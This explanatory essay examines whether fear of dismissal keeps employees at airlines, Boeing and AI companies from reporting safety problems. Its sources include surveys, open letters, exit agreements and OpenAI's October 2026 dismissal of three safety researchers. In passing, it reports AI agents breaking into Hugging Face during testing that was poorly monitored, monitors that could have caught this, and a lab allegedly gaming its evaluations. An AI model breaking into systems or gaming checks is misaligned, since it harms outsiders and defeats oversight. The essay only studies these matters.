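The European Union's Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, extends just culture to employers across the EU. It replaced a 2003 directive that, like the Danish law, called for mandatory, confidential and non-punitive reporting. The regulation defines just culture as not punishing people for actions or decisions that match their experience and training, but not tolerating gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Employers may not use a report to treat the reporter, or anyone the report mentions, less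 favourably. This protection does not apply to wilful misconduct, or to a serious disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure of professional care. Each organisation must write its own just culture rules after consulting staff representatives, and each country must name a body that employees can complain to if an employer breaks them.

It is debatable whether skipping the flap check would count as wilful misconduct in the EU. If the captain keeps quiet because he is unsure, the airline learns neither about his mistake nor that many of its pilots skip the check. Just culture offers the least protection for routine, deliberate shortcuts, though these may be what a company most needs to hear about.

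### How often airline crew stay silent

A form sent after a flight cannot stop a mistake while it is happening, so crew members also have to speak up to each other during the flight. In *Silence That May Kill*, Bienefeld and Grote (2012) surveyed 1,751 pilots and cabin crew at a European airline. On average, respondents said they had stayed silent on half of the occasions when they could have raised a safety problem. *Speaking Up?* (2017), a blog post that reproduces the study's results, gives the figures by rank, including those for pursers (chief flight attendants).

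| | Captains | First officers | Pursers | Flight attendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often they spoke up | 87% | 31% | 28% | 58% |
| **Reasons for one remembered silence** | | | | |
| Fear of punishment | 0% | 23% | 67% | 81% |
| Fear of damaging relationships | 53% | 43% | 15% | 42% |
| Futility | 0% | 33% | 23% | 51% |
| Conflict between safety and efficiency | 21% | 14% | 70% | 29% |
| Time pressure | 20% | 11% | 41% | 13% |

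Fear of punishment was far more common among these crews than fear for one's career was in the hospital studies that Archer and colleagues reviewed, but it does not explain which ranks spoke up least. Flight attendants mentioned punishment most often, yet they spoke up nearly twice as often as first officers, who mentioned it much less. First officers more often worried about their relationship with the captain, whom they sit beside for hours.

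"Punishment" is also broader than dismissal. No captain gave punishment as a reason, although an airline can dismiss captains too. Captains have no superior on the aircraft, and they may have been thinking of punishment by such a superior. The study covered a single airline and relied on people's memories of their own behaviour, which may be unreliable for events long past.

### Crew resource management

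Since the early 1980s, airlines have tried to reduce this silence through crew resource management, which is training in teamwork and communication. It teaches junior crew to state concerns clearly and captains to invite them. In one version, a first officer tells the captain that she is concerned, then that she is uncomfortable, and then that the situation is unsafe. If he still does not respond, she takes over the aircraft.

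Bienefeld and Grote found high rates of silence after decades of such training. In *The Persistence of Safety Silence*, Perkins, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) report that most of the pilots they surveyed had, as first officers, hesitated to share safety information or been silenced after sharing it. They conclude that the training does not adequately equip captains to make a flight deck psychologically safe. Crews might have been even quieter without the training, so neither result shows that it has failed.

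Recordings from real flights don't depend on people's memories. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, analysed cockpit voice recorder transcripts from 172 aircraft that had accidents. They coded 14,128 turns of conversation for whether crew raised concerns and how others responded. Crew members had spoken up in all but two of the accidents. Both speaking up and listening changed over the decades in which the training spread, but only in countries where people are less accepting of unequal power. Noort and colleagues take this as evidence that the training has been partly effective. Other changes in aviation over that time may also have contributed.

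Those recordings do not show that crew nearly always speak up, because a pilot who can see that he may die has a stronger reason to speak than one who notices a minor error on an ordinary flight. They also leave out many flights on which somebody spoke up, the captain listened and the plane landed safely. The transcripts do show that speaking up is often not enough. In 1978, for example, United Airlines Flight 173 ran out of fuel and crashed after the captain failed to act on his crew's warnings. A guarantee against dismissal might have made the crew bolder, but it would not have made the captain act on what they told him.

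### Boeing's safety culture

Aviation's reporting systems are best developed for people who operate aircraft. Workers at Boeing, which builds them, have described a very different experience. In 2020, after two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX, Congress ordered a review of Boeing's safety culture. The FAA appointed a panel of 24 experts, who spent about a year interviewing staff and studying documents. They published their findings in February 2024, weeks after a piece of fuselage blew off a 737 MAX in flight.

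Koenig (2024), for the Associated Press, reports that the panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and workers. Employees responsible for checking aircraft questioned whether they could raise problems without retaliation. According to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*, workers also doubted that a report would change anything. This combination of fear and futility was also present in the NHS.

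The panel found that the Boeing managers who decided pay, promotions and discipline were usually also in charge of investigating safety reports, sometimes about their own part of the company, according to Skift's *Boeing's Safety Culture Falls Short, FAA Expert Panel Says*. This could make the fear reasonable, because an inspector who reported a fault might be reporting it to the person who would write her next performance review. NASA's system avoids this by giving the report to an outsider, and the airline programmes reduce the risk by putting a union representative and an FAA inspector on the committee.

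Many employees also did not know how to report. Procedures and training kept changing, and most staff could not show that they knew about Boeing's efforts to improve its safety culture. Managers had described a strong commitment to safety, but the panel found no "objective evidence" of a commitment that matched the company's descriptions (Isidore and Wallace, 2024, *FAA finds aircraft maker's culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation*).

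The findings are good evidence that staff believed reporting was risky, but they don't show how many problems went unreported. AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in ‘Boeing’s Safety Journey’* notes that the panel's task did not include investigating particular incidents, so the panel could not establish whether anyone had kept quiet about a fault that later caused an incident.

Boeing replied that it had taken important steps since 2020 to encourage employees to speak up, and had more work to do. The FAA told the company to produce a plan with dates for carrying out each recommendation. The agency accepted all 53 recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing alone, in *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), a statement updated that September. It said it was tracking their completion but did not say how many Boeing had completed.

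In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations. In one, the agency said, a Boeing employee pressed a colleague to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could deliver it on time. The colleague, who checked aircraft on the FAA's behalf, had already decided that the plane did not meet the required standards. The violations took place between September 2023 and February 2024, so they support the panel's account of Boeing at that time but do not show whether its staff have since become less afraid.

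## Job security and fear of reporting at AI companies

Boeing's staff described their fears to an expert panel appointed by a regulator. Nobody appears to have published a comparable inquiry into an AI company. The evidence for premise 1, that AI staff believe they could lose their jobs for reporting a problem, comes from open letters, journalists, campaigners and small studies, and most of it concerns people who chose to talk.

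### What a dismissal would cost

AI companies pay researchers partly in shares, which usually vest over several years, meaning that employees come to own them in instalments. An employee who loses her job normally forfeits any unvested shares. Suppose an evaluator received shares worth $4 million when she joined, vesting evenly over four years, and has been at the company for two. If the company dismissed her now, she would lose $2 million, or $4 million if the share price had doubled since then. Staff therefore have more to lose by annoying their managers when AI shares rise in value.

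A rival company might make up the pay that an employee loses through dismissal. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and anyone with such an offer would have little to fear from dismissal. But most AI staff can't count on one. In September xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, laid off about 500 people who labelled data for its chatbot, Grok. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, including some in its long-established research laboratory, but spared the new group for which it had been recruiting at high pay.

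The wider job market for programmers also seems to have worsened. In *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it* (2022), Widder told software engineers with unmet ethical concerns that they could move to another employer with little or no loss of pay. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) quotes Andrew Duca, the founder of a tax software company, who sees "even more fear" that someone who loses a job won't find another. Duca also thinks high pay keeps most developers quiet. These are opinions about programmers in general, and experienced AI researchers probably have better prospects.

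Few companies train the most advanced models, so someone who wants to test them before release has few places to work. If a manager tells friends at two rival companies that an evaluator is difficult, the evaluator may lose the job offers that would have made dismissal bearable.

A foreign researcher on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another employer to sponsor her, change to a different status or leave the country. Losing a job can therefore be much worse for one evaluator than for another with the same contract and shares. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) found in *It's about power* that insecurity about money and immigration status limited what software engineers could do about their ethical concerns.

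Safety researchers have a further reason to feel insecure, because companies may disband their teams. According to AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*, a collection of cases from AI and other technology companies, OpenAI disbanded two dedicated safety teams in under two years, and xAI's safety organisation had two or three people for most of 2025. A company that disbands a team may move its members to other jobs, but if there aren't enough jobs for everyone, awkward reports could count against the people who made them, as they could in a layoff based on rankings.

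These facts show that many AI staff would lose a lot of money if they were dismissed, but not how likely they are to be dismissed for reporting a problem. As of mid-2025, no major AI company had published figures on how well its reporting system worked, so staff had to judge the risk from rumours and the few cases that became public.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and threatened to take back their vested equity if they did not comply. AIWI cites a forum post according to which the agreements had bound more than 500 former employees for life.

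Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign the company's exit agreement, which put at risk about $2 million of vested equity, some 85% of his family's net worth. His refusal drew public attention to the agreements. After Vox reported on them that May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement clause from its exit papers and told former employees that they were released from it, unless it had been mutual.

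AIWI notes that only five people have publicly confirmed their release. Most people would have no reason to announce it, so this figure does not show how many remain bound.

The agreements matter here because leaving a company should make reporting safer. An evaluator who kept quiet to protect her job loses that reason when she leaves, but under OpenAI's old terms she would have had to stay quiet to protect her savings. However, the agreements covered public criticism by people who were leaving, and did not stop current staff from telling a manager about an old checkpoint. The number of signatures, 500, also does not mean that 500 warnings were suppressed, since someone with nothing to criticise loses little by signing.

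### What people inside the labs say

In March 2024 the consultancy Gladstone AI published a report for the US State Department on AI risks. It had spoken with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes some of their concerns. One person said their lab lacked adequate measures to contain a very powerful model. Another, with "direct knowledge" of a lab's practices, judged that the lab was gaming its evaluations.

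One of the report's authors said that many of these people expected to lose their influence over future decisions if they went public. This fear may be strongest among those who care most about safety. In the earlier inequality, caring about strangers raises B, the value of getting a problem fixed. It also raises L, because an evaluator who loses her job can't catch the faults in the next model. She might reasonably stay silent about a small problem now so that she still has her job when a large one appears. Gladstone did not name the people it quoted or their labs. It was also arguing for government action, so it may have chosen the more alarming examples.

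"Right to Warn", a June 2024 open letter asking for protection for staff who warn about AI risks, had 13 signatories. They said that some of them reasonably feared retaliation. All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, and the only current employee to give a name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Signing did not shut Nanda out of the industry, nor another signatory, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Ziegler. Two years later Nanda was still at Google and Ziegler was working at Anthropic. Their careers are weaker evidence of what would have happened to the four OpenAI employees if they had signed by name.

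AIWI has interviewed current and former staff of leading AI companies about reporting channels. One expected subtle, indirect consequences for using an official channel, rather than dismissal. Another knew little about the company's procedures and felt uncomfortable asking. AIWI quoted them in a campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, so it had a reason to choose striking remarks. Still, the first answer doesn't fit premise 1 very well. Someone who expects worse assignments and colder colleagues fears retaliation, but a promise of job security would not reassure her much.

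AIWI also designed an anonymous survey with Coventry University. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers subjects including barriers to speaking up. AIWI has promised a report but does not appear to have published any results as of early December 2026. It tries to exclude impostors by asking trivial questions that only insiders could answer. It also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, although it promises elsewhere to collect no metadata. The survey will have trouble reaching the most frightened employees, who might abandon it if they noticed this contradiction.

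*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing equity.

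It would be unwise to apply the 82% to OpenAI or Anthropic without knowing how Movchan found these people or how many worked at leading labs. The figure also combines safety concerns with ordinary worries about accuracy, and it counts anyone who stayed silent in even one meeting during their career. Milliken and colleagues found a similar share of silent employees two decades ago, mostly outside AI. The reasons for staying silent are more informative than the total. If these workers fear blacklisting, the strong demand for their skills reassures them less than an outsider might expect.

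### Studies of other technology workers

Researchers have studied ethical concerns among technology workers more carefully than among staff at the leading AI labs. Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21 of them. They recruited people with ethical concerns through social media, message boards and a blog for programmers. Because these people volunteered, the study does not estimate how common such concerns are.

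The response to a concern depended partly on what it threatened. One engineer reported a fault affecting the safety of construction cranes. His colleagues, nervous after several well-known crane accidents, investigated and found a data entry error. Another engineer worked for a payday lender and objected to the business itself. "It's not really a concern you can raise", he said, because the founders would tell him to leave. The invented evaluator's finding falls somewhere between these two, because rerunning a test is a small technical job but may delay a launch that managers care about very much.

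*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, mostly staff responsible for AI ethics at technology companies. Launch deadlines were a common obstacle. One interviewee, called Dave in the paper, had started his company's work on AI ethics. He realised that if a problem surfaced close to a launch, he would have to be the whistleblower, with "really no protections in place for me", and he left before that happened.

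Frequent reorganisations made reporting problems harder. One intern had three bosses in three months. An evaluator who has slowly learned that her manager takes bad news well may have to build that trust again with a new one.

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews. Many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four of those who took part would not let the researchers record them. The study therefore probably missed some of the people with the most to fear. One director at a large technology company said that ethical problems rarely surfaced there because it was "well-managed", although academics had repeatedly criticised its algorithms for racial bias. He may have heard of few problems because staff rarely reported them to him, just as the hospital managers might have mistaken a low count of drug errors for safety.

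Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, found that among 217 software practitioners, members of marginalised groups, including women and disabled people, reported ethical concerns more often and felt more able to address them. This complicates the idea that people with less power keep quiet. Ali and colleagues' interviewees, by contrast, thought that raising problems was riskier for such staff. Both could be true if people who expect trouble sometimes speak anyway. Olson and colleagues recruited through a website that pays people about €11 an hour to answer questionnaires, so their sample probably includes few researchers with millions of dollars in unvested shares.

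Two publications describe different obstacles to raising concerns. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes interviews with engineers in technology, finance, chip manufacturing and research. The lead researcher, Alessia Vlasceanu, said they worked in organisations where raising concerns "costs you professionally". In *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), practitioners said they were exhausted because colleagues kept dismissing their concerns about fairness as impractical. They had already spoken up more than once, so their difficulty was mainly that doing so had little effect.

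Managers may underestimate employees' fear of reporting. HRreview's *Employees 'stay silent' over harmful AI errors at work* covers a survey of 2,400 executives and employees at companies in general, not AI labs. Three in ten employees felt unsafe reporting harmful or unethical conduct by AI within their company because they feared retaliation, while 90% of executives thought staff were comfortable raising concerns about AI.

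### Letters, leaks and resignations

Many AI staff have expressed safety concerns in public. On 28 July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A few days later, it had 1,324 signatories (Willison, 2026).

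*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the list from the first day, has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Even so, 267 people, nearly a quarter, signed anonymously. Some may have feared their managers, while others may have just wanted to avoid attention from journalists or strangers online.

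Signing this letter is very different from reporting a problem with one's own team's evaluation. The letter accuses no colleague, reveals nothing confidential, and asks the government, rather than the signatory's manager, to act. An employer could hardly punish a thousand people for signing it, especially when its own leaders had signed. Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, signed it, but so did the company's chief scientist, so her signature is an unlikely reason for her dismissal.

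If the evaluator reports the old checkpoint, she identifies a particular document and implies that a particular person misled its readers. She may also delay a launch two days away, and her manager will probably know who reported it. She could face a high risk of dismissal and strong disapproval from colleagues, even if everybody who signed the letter faced almost none of either. Conversely, a shy engineer who would never sign a public statement might readily report a bad test because checking tests is her job. The number of signatures is therefore a poor guide to how many safety reports people make.

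Another letter came closer to confronting employers, because its signatories openly opposed a decision their bosses might make. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand staff urged their own companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen restrictions on how it could use AI. But they too acted as a large group, on a dispute that newspapers were already covering.

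Other staff have gone to journalists. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. AIWI found 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders at AI and other technology companies raised concerns anonymously through the press. In one, from April 2025, insiders said that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days and had tested earlier versions of its models rather than the ones it released. The invented evaluator found almost exactly the same thing. These insiders were willing to report the problem, though not necessarily to a manager. AIWI judged that internal channels were missing, inadequate or part of the problem in all 16 cases. More leaks could therefore mean that staff have become bolder, or that they have stopped trusting their managers.

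Employees who disclose problems anonymously may not stay anonymous for long. One of AIWI's cases, from February 2026, describes a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI's security team built to identify which employees had access to leaked information, by comparing news stories based on leaks with internal messages and documents. Employees who know about such a tool have reason to rate their own risk higher.

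Some people raise safety concerns only after leaving, when their employer can no longer fire them. KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'* describes several AI employees who have "loudly quit" over safety.

### Nobody has measured under-reporting in an AI lab

No published study appears to have measured what share of safety problems inside an AI lab goes unreported. Researchers would need a count of problems that does not depend on reports. AI labs could supply one more easily than most hospitals, because computers record much of what their models do. A team with the kind of access OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research could list the risky incidents in a lab's logs and check how many of them staff had reported. Evaluation shortcuts would be harder to count, though comparing launch documents with the test files would reveal the evaluator's old checkpoint.

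A survey could test Premise 1 if the researchers invited a random sample of staff and most of them replied. Until someone runs one, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that some people at some AI companies think reporting a problem would damage their careers. They mention lost influence, lost shares, blacklisting and subtle punishments at least as readily as dismissal. Nobody knows whether they are a tenth of the staff or most of them.

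Even a good survey of fear among AI researchers would not show whether premise 2 is true, because researchers may be afraid and report problems anyway, as the European airline's flight attendants often did.

Most of the evidence also dates from before October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers. According to NPR, the researchers warned that their dismissal was having a chilling effect on former colleagues, and OpenAI replied that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. Colleagues who believe the researchers may now consider reporting much riskier than they did in the summer, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

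## Dismissals and ignored warnings at AI companies

A dismissal is evidence for the fear in premise 1 only if it was connected to a safety report. To judge that, an outsider needs to know what the person reported and to whom, what reason the employer gave, and what links the report to the dismissal. The cases below offer hardly any evidence on whether colleagues then reported less.

### Earlier disputes at Google and OpenAI

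In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's research team on AI ethics, wrote a paper with colleagues about the risks of large language models. According to AIWI, her manager approved the paper, executives then blocked its publication, and Google pushed her out. Google said that the paper had overlooked relevant research and that Gebru had resigned. She had told the company she would arrange a date to leave unless it met certain conditions, and Google replied that it was accepting her resignation immediately.

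Gebru and Google agree that she left because of the argument over the paper, so the link is unusually clear. They disagree about who ended her employment, and about whether the executives objected to the paper's quality or to its message. According to AIWI, the case led to an open letter with 7,000 signatures, an inquiry from the US Congress and changes to Google's work on AI ethics. Many people were evidently willing to protest, but some of Gebru's colleagues may still have become more careful about what they wrote in their next paper.

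OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He disputed this, saying he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had sent board members a memo criticising the company's defences against theft by foreign governments. He said OpenAI formally warned him over the memo and cited it again when dismissing him. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal.

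Aschenbrenner says the company itself linked his report to his dismissal, but the evidence is his own memory of a private conversation. Company politics could also have played a part. The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* refers to Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had joined a failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive five months earlier.

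The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2026 that OpenAI had also dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex. She called this "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. The only public link between her objection and her dismissal is that the dismissal came later.

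Outspoken people sometimes break rules, and companies sometimes enforce a rule only against people they already want to remove. Looking at how a company treated employees who did the same thing without having criticised it can help distinguish these cases. Aschenbrenner's memo probably mattered if OpenAI only warned others for sharing a similar document, and probably did not if it dismissed them too. Neither company has published such a comparison.

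### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni on 1 October 2026. A week later they published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at the company. In it they describe their work and answer the accusations they had heard. Korbak and Balesni had studied how far people can monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Both had also worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Wang had helped lead a programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

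Each reports a different reason for the dismissal. The table combines the letter with their social media posts, as NPR quoted them.

| | Reason the researcher reports | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | He was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, and tried to follow policies that the company was still writing |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
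| Wang | Accessing an executive's email | She had permission, for recruiting, and had asked the IT department to end it. She opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes |

Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave him no details of what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. He also described a meeting with the head of safety, after which a security guard took his badge and walked him out (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

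In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), OpenAI said a "thorough investigation" had established that all three broke its rules on sensitive information. It told NPR that they had broken the rules more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It told Fortune, Forlini's magazine, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. It has not said publicly which rules each person broke, or how. Chan reports that OpenAI also denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out".

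On 1 September The Information published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly made its reasoning harder for people to follow. Free Press Journal, summarising The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI suspected a leak and began looking for the source. That month its security staff called the three into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher.

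*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Greenblatt was then working at Redwood Research, one of the two organisations that OpenAI had invited to examine the break-in, and that the chats were set to delete messages automatically. An employee might choose that setting to hide a leak, or because she uses it for all her chats. Either way, messages that might have settled the dispute may no longer exist. The three researchers deny that they were The Information's source and write that they do not know who was. They also argue that they had no motive, since the article undermined their efforts to get AI companies to agree on limits for models that people can't monitor.

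It is not clear that OpenAI dismissed any of them over a safety report. According to Free Press Journal, they had campaigned inside the company for outside scrutiny of its AI systems. But Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, notes that whatever they allegedly shared may have had nothing to do with the incidents OpenAI was slow to disclose. She also quotes a lawyer who knew of no law protecting disclosures to private safety groups. Going by the timing, the dismissals on 1 October could have been a response to either METR's report on the break-in, published in late August, or The Information's article, published days later.

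Wang's account includes the clearest example of a report, because she told the executive about her own mistake. The US airline programmes would normally protect someone who promptly reported their own inadvertent error. If her colleagues believe that OpenAI dismissed her for the mistake she reported, they have a reason to hide their own. OpenAI has not confirmed that the email was the reason, and says that she and the others each broke its rules more than once.

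The researchers write that communications about their dismissal, inside and outside the company, have made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They had already left, so they must have relied on what those colleagues told them or on their own judgement. They also had an interest in presenting their dismissal as harmful. But people who are afraid to speak are unlikely to say so publicly, and friends who have just left may be among the few they would tell. OpenAI gave NPR an internal memo in which a research leader told staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". A company that did dismiss people for that reason would probably write the same thing, so the memo offers little reassurance to anyone who already distrusts OpenAI.

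On 29 October twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar, wrote to Altman about the dismissals. Constantin reports that they sent 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers". That description does not quite fit the researchers' own account, because they say they gave no confidential information to anyone outside the company.

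OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply by early December, and no court or regulator appears to have published a finding on the dismissals. The researchers had warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. That has not happened so far, and in mid-November OpenAI named METR as one of four organisations that would have assessors inside the company.

### How an unexplained dismissal could deter colleagues

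Even a justified dismissal can frighten other staff if they can't find out the reason for it. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that her company punishes people for raising safety concerns. She would expect an outspoken safety researcher to be dismissed in one year out of ten at a company that does this, and in one year out of fifty at a company that doesn't, because outspoken people, like anyone else, sometimes break rules.

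Now her company dismisses an outspoken researcher and gives no details. By her figures, 200 of every 1,000 companies like hers punish people for raising concerns, and 20 of those 200 would dismiss an outspoken researcher in a given year. Of the other 800, 16 would do so. Her company is therefore one of 36, of which 20 punish people for raising concerns. Her estimate of the chance that her company does so should rise from 20% to about 56%.

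If reporting a problem at a company that punishes reports carries a 5% risk of dismissal, and dismissal would cost her $2 million, her expected cost of reporting rises from $20,000 to about $56,000. Her reasoning is sensible given what she knows, although the researcher may really have leaked secrets. If the company could prove to her that he had, her estimate of the chance that it punishes reports should stay at 20%, because she would expect dismissals for proven leaks to be about equally common at either kind of company.

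These figures are invented, and they cover only her fear of a vindictive employer. She may also not know what the company now forbids. Korbak and colleagues write that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". Employees who know that a colleague was dismissed for sending a design document can avoid doing the same, but if they have heard only that he talked too much to outsiders, they may stop answering METR's questions.

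This uncertainty should affect some reports more than others. A frightened evaluator might still tell her manager that a launch document relies on an old checkpoint, since that is little like messaging an outside researcher on Signal. She would probably be more reluctant to tell a visiting assessor, even one the company had invited to look for that kind of problem.

An employer has reasonable grounds for withholding details. Describing a leak may reveal the secret or show other people how investigators trace leaks. The former employee also has a claim to privacy and may sue the company over what it discloses. A company may even have a legitimate reason to want a dismissal to deter others, if the aim is to prevent leaks of trade secrets. OpenAI could also argue that its staff had plenty of evidence that they may speak freely. Korbak and colleagues note that 394 of them signed the July petition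 on slowing AI development, and OpenAI has not stated any objection to the petition.

But a company can let others check its reasons without publishing them. It could give dismissed employees a written statement of the rule they broke and let them decide whether to release it. It could also ask someone staff trust to examine the evidence, including how the company treated others who broke the same rule, and to publish only a conclusion. Balesni wrote that he invited OpenAI to put any specific concerns to the three directly. In their letter, they also asked the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Publishing clear rules would help current staff, whoever is right about the dismissals, and would reveal nothing about the three.

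### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

Fear did not stop two OpenAI employees from emailing senior executives, months before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, with concerns that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which is based on messages its reporters had seen, executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time.

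The executives had the information and put the schedule first, which counts against premise 3. More reports would not necessarily have prevented this failure to act. A guarantee that nobody would lose their job for speaking up would have changed nothing, because the two employees had already spoken up. Anyone who heard about the reply would have had good reason to think another warning would be futile.

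Some evidence suggests that acting on the warning could have helped. Constantin reports that OpenAI later replayed the events leading up to the break-in through its new monitoring system, which flagged the problem more than 30 hours in advance, possibly early enough to shut the agents down. However, the engineers who built the new monitors already knew about the break-in, which makes it easier to detect in a replay than it would have been the first time. If OpenAI had acted on the warning, it might also have built a weaker monitoring system than the one it used in the replay.

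Hindsight may make the executives look more negligent than they were. Employees at a large AI company probably send many warnings, and journalists have more reason to write about one that came true than about 50 that did not. To judge how the executives handled warnings in general, one would need to know how many they received, how many they acted on, and how many of the rest turned out to matter. Still, the warning was about monitoring models during testing, which is when the agents broke into Hugging Face.

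After The New York Times reported the emails, the House Democrats raised them with Altman and pointed out that OpenAI had not mentioned them when it answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August. A written report that managers ignore can still help outsiders find out later what a company knew. This does not help the people harmed in the meantime, but it may give executives a reason to take later warnings more seriously.

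### Anonymous reports of shorter testing

In April 2025, insiders told journalists that OpenAI had cut its safety testing to days. According to AIWI, they also said that testers who had previously been given six months found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. A test lasting a few days could have missed those capabilities. Automated tests might have found them faster, though, so a shorter period is not necessarily worse. AIWI did not ask any of the companies on its list to confirm the accounts.

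It is not known whether these insiders had first complained to a manager, and AIWI mentions no dismissals. Their report would have told the company nothing new, because whoever shortened the schedule already knew about it, but it did inform the public and regulators. Here, too, the problem was a decision by managers, which a better internal reporting line might not have changed.

The hypothetical evaluator's case may be different. If her manager doesn't know that the results come from a three-week-old checkpoint, telling him might be enough to get the tests rerun. Premise 3 is more plausible for mistakes and oversights than for risks that executives have knowingly accepted. Newspapers mostly cover cases of knowingly accepted risk, because an evaluator whose manager corrects the table has nothing to report to a journalist.

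### Why famous cases exaggerate the risk

An evaluator who reads about whistleblowers could easily conclude that most people who report a problem suffer for it. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied 30 cases chosen at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Employers or others retaliated in 57% to 67% of the cases. The whistleblower unjustly lost a job in 20% to 30%, and suffered career harm in 43% to 57%. Beri and Baker give ranges because they could not establish the facts in every case.

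Those percentages do not measure the risk of making an ordinary safety report. Beri and Baker acknowledge that they sampled only well-known cases in which the disclosure succeeded. Retaliation may help make a case well known, because newspapers are more likely to cover an engineer who lost her job than one whose manager fixed the fault.

A made-up example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose 1,000 employees report a problem and employers retaliate against 30 of them. Ten of those 30 cases become famous, but only five of the other 970 do. Anyone who studied only the 15 famous cases would find retaliation in 67% of them, although the true rate was 3%.

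The sample also differs from ordinary reporting because half of the whistleblowers first took their concerns to somebody outside the organisation, and at least 83% eventually did. The evaluator would probably begin with her manager and might never need to go further. Employers are more likely to retaliate once a dispute is public, and whistleblowers are more likely to go public after retaliation, so retaliation and going public would often occur together even if ordinary reports were fairly safe.

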